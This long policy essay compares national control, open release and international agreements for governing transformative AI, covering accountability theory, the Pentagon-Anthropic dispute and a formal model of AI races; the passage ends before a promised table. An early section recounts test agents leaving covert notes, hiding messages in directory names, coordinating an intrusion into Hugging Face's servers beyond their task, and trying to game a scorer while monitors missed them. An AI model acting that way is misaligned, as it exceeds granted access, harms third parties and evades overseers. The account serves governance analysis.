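# National monopoly, open release or international agreement: comparing ways to control transformative AI

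## The three paths and the tests they must meet

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy, society and national security about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about who should control it. Some want one state to take charge of building it. Some want developers to publish their systems for everyone to use. Others want states to make binding agreements about it or to build the systems together.

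A closely related term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, instead set the bar at the level of the most competent humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, defines transformative AI as, roughly, AGI capable enough to affect the whole economy, the labour market and national security. These differences in definition matter more for forecasting when such AI will arrive than for deciding who should be in charge of it, since any of these systems would shift power towards whoever directs it.

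Developers train an AI model with a program that adjusts its weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model and alter it. Compute means the chips and computation needed to train or run a model. Engineers measure the amount of computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-2 took 2×10²¹ FLOP and training its successor GPT-4 took 2×10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. He thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, if adding compute continued to improve performance.

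Because of costs like these, a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, now decide what frontier AI to train, how to test it and when to release it. Belfield expected regulators to have to deal with only five to ten of the world's biggest companies, because no university or start-up could raise the money. Bostrom knew of no frontier project run by a national government or an international body, at least in public. A host government could in principle forbid a product or halt development. But the duties that Belfield found taking shape in 2024 mostly required companies to tell the government about large training runs, security measures, big data centres and safety test results, and so left the decisions with the companies. This company-led arrangement is the baseline that any alternative must improve on.

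### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well agents find and exploit software flaws. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI left out the filters that block high-risk cyber work in its public products. It relied instead on sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without internet access. The sandboxes had one opening, a store of software packages called Artifactory.

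According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training runs left one another notes in Artifactory from 12 May, and one of them reached the internet through it on 26 May. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May. On 4 July, the agents' traffic took Artifactory down. The people who led the response did not know about the notes. They rebuilt Artifactory, which happened to erase the notes, and testing resumed.

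By 8 July the agents had a new board, where they encoded messages in directory names. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had tasks with no solution. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags anyway, but they assumed from the published paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw.

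On 10 July an agent found and shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials that were exposed on the internet. The next day agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by 12 July they had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines. In some reasoning logs, agents noted that all this was outside their task. One agent waited until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and a few refused to take part. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not contain the check the agents were trying to bypass, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

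Accounts of the agents' motive differ. OpenAI (2026), in its first notice of 21 July, described models searching for test solutions, and Hugging Face's investigators interpreted the traces in much the same way. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. It used about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning, which are better evidence of motive than server logs, but it relied on AI tools to review them and says those tools are often unreliable.

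Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, using open-source models, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and two days later the company said publicly that the agents were its own. It already monitored models' reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests. OpenAI wrote that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running in July. The company brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings. It locked away the weights of the internal research model that had driven most of the attack, paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

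In September another research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, by which time it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

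One company chose the test, the safeguards, the length of the pause and the date of the restart. Hugging Face, whose servers the agents broke into, had no part in those choices. Public authorities got involved afterwards. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September, as Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in November.

The people involved drew different lessons from the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whom OpenAI quoted in its notice, took it as proof that safety needs openness and "broad access to AI for every defender". OpenAI wrote of the need to pace capabilities when safeguards lag, and of risks that require the whole industry's attention. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), Bonta blamed a company culture that puts growth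 before safety and wants a court to impose the missing safeguards.

### Three answers to who decides

A national government can take charge of AI development. In the milder form, soft nationalisation, the state steers companies through contracts, orders, licences or ownership stakes. In a national project, one government runs or directs a single frontier effort and merges or bars its domestic rivals. The usual model for such a project is the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI.

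Under open release, a developer publishes the model's weights, and anyone with enough chips can run, study and change the model without asking permission. The developer can't recall the copies. Hugging Face's use of open models to contain the attack counts in favour of this path because a defender could act without waiting for a supplier's consent. But attackers get the same access, and OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon.

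International control can mean an agreement or a joint project. An international agreement limits what its parties may develop or use, and it needs verification, a way for them to check on one another. Belfield's version is based on nuclear governance. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would monitor national rules, and countries that stayed outside could not import the most advanced chips. In a joint project, several states own and govern a single effort to build AI systems, on the model of CERN, the European physics laboratory, or Intelsat, a consortium of states that ran communication satellites.

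Most real proposals mix these paths. Belfield combines domestic regulation, the agency and the chip agreement with a development project that the United States would lead and share with its allies and companies. Bostrom keeps private companies but opens their shares to investors and governments worldwide, under the host government's rules and whatever international agreements prove feasible. In one version of his model, the host government also favours a single company and hinders its competitors, which moves the model partway towards a national project. It is therefore more useful to compare proposals by who has final authority over training and over the weights than by their labels. That authority may differ between the largest models and the rest.

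### Two meanings of control

The word "control" refers to two separate problems in this debate. The first is keeping AI systems under human direction, as in the phrase "loss of control" or OpenAI's statement that systems must remain under "meaningful human control". The second is deciding which humans direct them.

Solving one of these problems does not solve the other. A government with a complete monopoly on a system might still be unable to steer it, and a perfectly obedient system could still serve a few people against everyone else. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might come to dominate all others, and that a superintelligence that escaped human direction might do the same. The Hugging Face attack was a failure of control in the first sense. The Senate investigation and the Californian lawsuit also concern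 the second, because they challenge a company's freedom to run such tests on its own terms.

### Security

Security covers four threats: accidents and loss of control, misuse, theft, and war. The July attack belongs to the first, since no human ordered it. Misuse is deliberate, and Belfield reports that governments fear frontier systems will help malicious actors make cyber-weapons and even biological weapons. Theft matters because a thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying for its training. According to Belfield, no company in 2024 met the third of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND. That level would probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees, but keeping out a hostile state requires the highest level.

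The risk of war comes from competition between states. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to AGI would encourage states to automate nuclear decisions, make the balance of power harder to judge and spread the fear of being overtaken. They note that the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that protect a nuclear deterrent. They reply that even an unfounded fear of a first strike can make states quick to attack. This seems right, and it means that security depends on what rivals believe about a project as well as on what the project can do.

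Measures against one threat can worsen another. For example, a government that hurries to stay ahead of its rivals may skip tests that would have prevented an accident.

### Legitimacy

Legitimacy is the acceptability of a power to the people subject to it. In research on the European Union, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished in 1999 between input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation and representation, and output legitimacy, which comes from policies that solve problems. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the decision-making process. In plain words, the three parts are who has a say, fair procedure and good results. An institution can be stronger in one part than in another, as with the European Central Bank, whose legitimacy rests mainly on its results. But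 Schmidt denies that more of one must mean less of another.

Applying this theory to AI raises the question of whose acceptance counts. Scharpf already thought the EU's shared identity was too weak for it to rely much on input legitimacy, and the people affected by frontier AI have almost no common institutions. Bostrom points out that a project belonging to the United States alone would exclude 95.8% of humanity from ownership and influence. Good results cannot easily substitute for input legitimacy, because any would come only after someone had received the power.

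In *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, Schmidt (2019) counts accountability among the criteria of fair procedure. Accountability deserves its own test because a body can consult widely and publish everything yet face no consequences for a bad decision.

### Accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court, auditor or journalist. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Without the possibility of consequences, the actor is only providing information. Transparency alone is not enough for accountability, because it does not require any particular body to scrutinise what is disclosed.

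The METR inquiry just about meets Bovens's definition of accountability. OpenAI was the actor, and METR was the forum that asked questions and judged some of its conduct. OpenAI took on the duty voluntarily, and the only consequence METR could impose was bad publicity, but Bovens allows both. Three researchers spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates under study, could redact non-public information, and left its own investigation and planned remedies out of scope. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that its wish not to deter other companies from inviting investigators influenced judgement calls in the drafting.

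A court can do more. California is seeking an injunction and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The state alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested this allegation, but if it is true, a company that chooses what to disclose can leave out most of its incidents.

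Bovens's definition of accountability is hard to apply to powerful AI for two reasons. The first is what he calls the "problem of many hands", in which outsiders cannot tell who within an organisation contributed what. The warning that one OpenAI team saw in May and the July responders missed fits this description well. The second is that accountability, in his sense, comes after the fact. There may be little a forum can do after an irreversible disaster, so accountability has to work beforehand, by making decision-makers behave better because they expect to answer for their actions later. Licences and direct orders also act beforehand, but in Bovens's terms they are forms of control, and a government may have plenty of control over AI companies without answering to anyone for how it uses that control.

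The three tests yield questions that fit any path, the baseline included.

| Test | Part | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Accident or loss of control | Who can stop a training run or a test, and would they find out in time? |
| Security | Misuse | Who can obtain the system, and can anyone withdraw it later? |
| Security | Theft | How many copies of the weights exist, and how strong a thief can their guards keep out? |
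| Security | War | Do other states fear being overtaken, and can they check whether the fear is justified? |
| Legitimacy | Who has a say | Which of the people affected take part in decisions, and which do not? |
| Legitimacy | Fair procedure | Do known rules bind the decision-makers, and can outsiders follow and influence the process? |
| Legitimacy | Good results | Who benefits, who bears the harm, and who does the measuring? |
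| Accountability | Actor and forum | Who must explain, and to which body? Does that body depend on the actor's goodwill? |
| Accountability | Explanation and judgement | Can the forum demand evidence and choose its own questions? |
| Accountability | Consequences | What can happen to the decision-makers after a bad judgement, and who can make it happen? |

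## How a government takes control of AI companies

A government can control an AI company without owning any of it. Ownership gives a claim on the company's profits and usually a vote, while control means deciding what the company trains, whom it serves and what its models refuse to do. A state rarely wants to make all of a company's decisions. The United States, for example, may care a great deal about cyber-weapons, military uses and keeping technology from China, but hardly at all about how a chatbot helps with tax returns. So it can use contracts, licences and orders to get what it wants on those few matters, without the expense and lawsuits of a takeover. A state can also hold shares in a company and have almost no say in its decisions.

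In soft nationalisation, a government adds controls over AI companies as its officials grow more worried, until regulation comes close to a takeover. These controls range from promises that a company can drop at will to the seizure of its assets.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

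The accord is one page long and sets out four layers of checks. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, above all in cyber-security, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that the models do not break into other systems. An internal team tests whether this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator tests it again. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

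The accord's measures are not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text leaves open whether laws or regulations will later require the same measures. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord has no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. Each company therefore picks its own examiner, and the findings go to the company's own board. The government gains a public standard for criticising signatories, but any company can leave without permission. Still, an internal team of this kind might have noticed before July that OpenAI was not monitoring its models' reasoning in the cyber tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

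On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that the order changes the government's vocabulary but not existing law.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the under secretary of defence for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, are members. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government. The Force coordinates federal policy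 and has 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks, cyber-security, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the effects of too much regulation. It also plans to hear from consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The Force first met in mid-October. Members adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study three areas: cyber-security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models and accountability for them. According to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), Clayton said they had also agreed on a way to make sure companies carry out the accord. In November the Justice Department set up its own task force to protect American AI from foreign actors and fraudsters.

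The Force is advisory, and the next president could disband it. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, objected that it had no lasting strategy authorised by Congress. Her party may soon be able to authorise one, because it won majorities in both chambers in November (Novak, *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*), though Trump could veto its bills.

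### Reporting duties and embedded evaluators

A duty to report is the mildest legally binding measure. Clayton said on 17 October that the Force was considering one for incidents, and gave the example of Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. He rejected the idea that a system's autonomy excuses its developer. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The Force's charter reportedly proposes to examine a wider duty covering security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round a system's safeguards.

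A US president can impose some reporting requirements without Congress. In a 2023 executive order, Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. An act of Congress would last longer and be harder for a company to challenge in court.

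A reporting duty gives the state early warning if companies report everything. California alleges that OpenAI did not, and an agency that sees only what a company sends it would struggle to detect omissions. One remedy is to embed evaluators who work inside the company and read its records themselves, as METR did at OpenAI by invitation and largely on the company's terms. An evaluator with a legal right of entry could choose which period to study and demand the records, and a company that wanted to keep the evaluator out would have to persuade a judge.

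### The Pentagon as a customer

Government departments also have power as customers. They can choose their suppliers, set the terms of a contract and vet the people who work on it. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began with ordinary purchasing and escalated within five months to some of the strongest measures short of a takeover.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the main record of what followed. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

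Vetting lets the state decide which companies and employees may handle secret work. A refusal is hard to contest because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that outside reviewers should not normally second-guess the reasons for denying a clearance. So far, vetting covers only people who do classified work. A government that wanted tighter control could extend it to a company's whole research staff, and restrict what they publish or which foreign employers they join.

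The Pentagon used a version of Claude called Claude Gov under a usage policy that was looser than the commercial one. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human decision. Anthropic could not see directly how the department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

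In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also wrote that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a lawful use could still be dangerous. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

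The department's case concerned who makes military decisions. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives on 24 February 2026 that their concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. There is a good democratic argument for his position, since voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. Amodei accepted part of this argument, writing that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But a supplier that declines a job leaves the decision with the government, which can still hire someone else.

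In January Hegseth had already ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. A procurement rule like this needs no new law, and it can change the behaviour of a whole industry if the customer is big enough. A company can refuse the clause, but it then loses the contract.

### The threat to compel Anthropic

At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

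Under the Act, the president can require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and to fill them before other orders. This is routine for products a company already sells, such as steel. The Pentagon, however, wanted terms that Anthropic did not offer anyone. The two limits were contractual, so an order could in principle have removed them without changing the model. An order to retrain a model to stop refusing certain tasks would go much further, and it is unsettled whether the Act allows this. Anthropic could have contested either order in court.

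The two threats are inconsistent, because a company whose product is so essential that the state must compel it to sell can hardly be a danger to the state's supply chain. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the district court's order, counted this inconsistency against the government.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, an hour and thirteen minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business. Formal notices followed in early March. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic but required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department also kept negotiating, and an official wrote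 after the ban that the two sides were "very close".

The designation punished Anthropic and warned other suppliers, but it also deprived the Pentagon of a model that Hegseth had praised for its "exquisite capabilities". He could have obtained Claude on his own terms only by compelling Anthropic to supply it, and the government never used the Defense Production Act to do so.

### Two courts, two laws

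The Pentagon relied on two laws, both written to keep saboteurs and spies out of government systems. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts and filed both challenges on 9 March.

Judge Lin in San Francisco heard the challenge to the designation under one law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, who is now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. Michael wrote it after two of the three measures it was meant to justify. The memorandum relied on the premise that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door once the model was running on a government system. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could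 not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing and misused the law. She also said that the department may buy its AI from whomever it likes.

The designation under the other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the judges declined to suspend it while they considered the case, weighing financial harm to one company against judicial interference with military purchasing "during an active military conflict". On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised and necessary. The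 majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions and no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but considered both irrelevant because this law concerns Anthropic's actions, whatever its motives.

Much depends on the meaning of "manipulate" in the law, which covers anyone who might sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to Anthropic's petition for a rehearing, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law is meant to cover, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

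The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Lin found that Anthropic has no back door, which addresses the fear that the company would tamper with a model already in use. The appeals court was worried about how Anthropic would build the next model, and the lack of a back door doesn't settle that. But the majority's reading is so broad that almost any AI company that sells to the Pentagon would "control" its product, since developers routinely train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic similarly argues in its petition that the ruling turns a law against hostile foreigners into one that reaches every contractor. Henderson's reading seems more natural for a law about sabotage.

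For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in work for the department. Contractors may use it in other work, and the rest of the government may buy it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

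Anthropic could contest the designations because it had money, lawyers and a constitutional right to criticise the government. A smaller company might have given in before the deadline. Judge Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against the government, on 26 March, less than three weeks after it sued. She issued her final ruling five months later. The company's relationship with the government survived the dispute. By August the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in sensitive work, and four days after Anthropic lost in the appeals court, Amodei signed the White House accord.

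### Public shares

A government can also become a shareholder. In August 2025 the United States took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, paid for largely with grants it had already promised the company. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Two months earlier it had taken a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy the firm. The share pays nothing, but it lets the president veto plant closures or a headquarters move.

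The companies agreed to both arrangements, but each needed something from the government. One needed money and the other needed permission for a merger. The government could bargain with an AI company in the same way over contracts, land or electricity for data centres. Shareholders who thought their directors had given away too much could sue. Without an agreement, the government would need a law to take shares, and the Constitution would require it to pay for them.

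A small, non-voting government stake in an AI company would give citizens a share of the profits without officials running the business. If AI replaces much paid work, that share could matter more to most people than who sits on the board. But the stake would not help the government stop a dangerous training run, because it would carry no vote. It would also give the government a reason to regulate the company lightly, since strict safety rules could lower the value of the government's shares. This conflict of interest gets worse as the stake grows. People in other countries would gain nothing from the stake, whereas they would benefit from the worldwide shareholding that Bostrom proposes.

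### China's many companies

The Chinese state exercises strong control over its AI companies while owning little of them. It does this mainly by deciding which services can be offered to the public. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The service's output must uphold "core socialist values". The measures do not cover research that a company does not offer to the public, so they restrict chatbot output more closely than model training.

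A government can also gain influence over a company by buying a small stake. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and received one of the three seats on its board, which an ordinary investor with 1% could not expect.

Much of the state's influence depends on neither rules nor shares. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks the authorities had stopped the initial public offering of his payments company, Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history. The regulators cited changes in the rules. Anthropic also faced severe measures after criticising officials, but it could challenge the measures before judges whom the government does not direct. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so a company there has little hope of overturning a decision that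 the leadership wants.

Yet Beijing has not merged China's AI developers into one. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others compete with one another. China's approach is thorough soft nationalisation, but it falls well short of a national project.

### Forced merger and nationalisation

American competition law lets officials block a merger but not order one. A president would almost certainly need authority from Congress to combine OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI laboratory against their will. In a wartime precedent, Woodrow Wilson took over the country's railways in December 1917 under a law passed the year before, and the government ran them as one system until 1920. Even then, the owners kept their property and received compensation.

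In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most US steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no power to do so, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given it to him.

Outright nationalisation would give the state ownership of the weights and chips and the right to direct the staff, although it could not easily stop researchers from resigning. Owners could contest the legal authority for the takeover, and also the price, since the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" for property the state takes. Google, Microsoft and Meta are each worth more than a trillion dollars. Buying only their AI laboratories would cost less, but the laboratories would be hard to separate because they share chips, data and products with the rest of each business.

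The best-known proposal for a national effort does not require any of this. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project so that the United States would reach AGI before China. It recommended long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, which would put them ahead of other orders. These measures would use procurement and the Defense Production Act on a very large scale.

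In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would bring frontier research into a single project by 2027 or 2028. He thought that no start-up could handle superintelligence, and that only a state could protect it from foreign spies and provide a proper chain of command. Another argument for public ownership, unrelated to war, is that if a handful of companies will one day do much of a country's work, citizens have a claim to the profits and to a say in how the systems develop.

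Opponents of nationalisation have good practical reasons. Competition between private companies helped give the United States its lead, and merging them would end that competition. A takeover would also bring years of litigation and a shock to the stock market. It would make the government the developer, main customer and regulator at once, leaving it unclear who could check it. And if contracts and orders already give officials what they want, they have little reason to take over the companies.

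Most of these objections are about money and political support, and they matter only while the danger seems moderate. A government that believed superintelligence would decide the balance of power might well find the money and the votes, as governments do in wartime. Or it might accumulate so many orders, vetting rules and vetoes that the companies were independent in little more than name.

The Anthropic dispute suggests that a government has much more reason to compel an AI company, and perhaps to take it over, when only that company has a system the military thinks it cannot do without. Hegseth could cut off Anthropic because, as he told the company, he had many other suppliers to choose from.

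## What a single national project does to racing, theft and the risk of war

Supporters of a national project expect it to make the country safer. If the government merged the AI companies, they would stop racing one another. The merged project would have more chips than any one company had, so it would pull further ahead of foreign rivals, and it would have fewer copies of the weights to guard. With a long and secure lead, it could slow down at the most dangerous stage and check that its systems do what people want.

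Any of these steps can fail even if the others hold. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the steps in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which compares one Western project with several. They found it very unclear whether merging the projects would do good or harm, but tentatively guessed harm, mainly because it would concentrate power.

### Racing at home

A company that fears being overtaken has a reason to skip safety work. Merging the companies into one project removes that reason, so the evidence on racing favours a single project, though perhaps not by much. Forethought points out that teams inside one project can still compete. Competition between companies also sometimes improves safety, because rivals look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

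Regulation could also slow competing companies without merging them. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three laboratories as they move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this transition takes 18 months when the laboratories race and 69 months under a common limit on the share of compute that each spends on making models more capable. The limit also reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%.

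Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted other parts of the model to them, so these figures are not forecasts. But the comparison suggests that a merger may be unnecessary, because the three laboratories slow down while remaining separate companies. The limit has to bind all three, because if one slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. The White House accord sets no limit on speed, and in Gan's model it leaves the race as fast as before. A merger therefore looks much better compared with today's voluntary promises than it would compared with a well-regulated industry.

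### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the number of competitors affects the risk of disaster when n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c, uniformly distributed between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

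A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity also measures a team's appetite for risk, since it equals the highest risk of disaster the team would accept to turn certain defeat by a perfectly safe rival into certain victory. A team with an enmity of 0.3 would accept a risk of up to 30%.

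The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, the teams are close together and one can win by cutting precautions, but the most capable team usually wins when µ is large.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth se to it, so its expected gain is εse/µ. But it also runs an extra risk in the races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, the teams choose total safety.

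With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. If one team drops to 0.49, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51%. Each extra win is worth 0.5, so the team gains 0.005. But the risk of disaster also rises by 0.01 in the half of races it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005 there. The gain and loss cancel out, so the team has no reason to change its safety level.

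A team's safety level, s, depends on what it knows about the other teams' capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. Weaker teams therefore take more risk. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the strongest always wins, and it takes only as many precautions as its lead over the second team, Δ, allows. It chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1. With capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

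Averaging over all the capabilities that chance could assign gives the total risk.

| What the teams know | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if µ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ < e; otherwise 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

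With µ fixed at 1, these formulas give the following risks.

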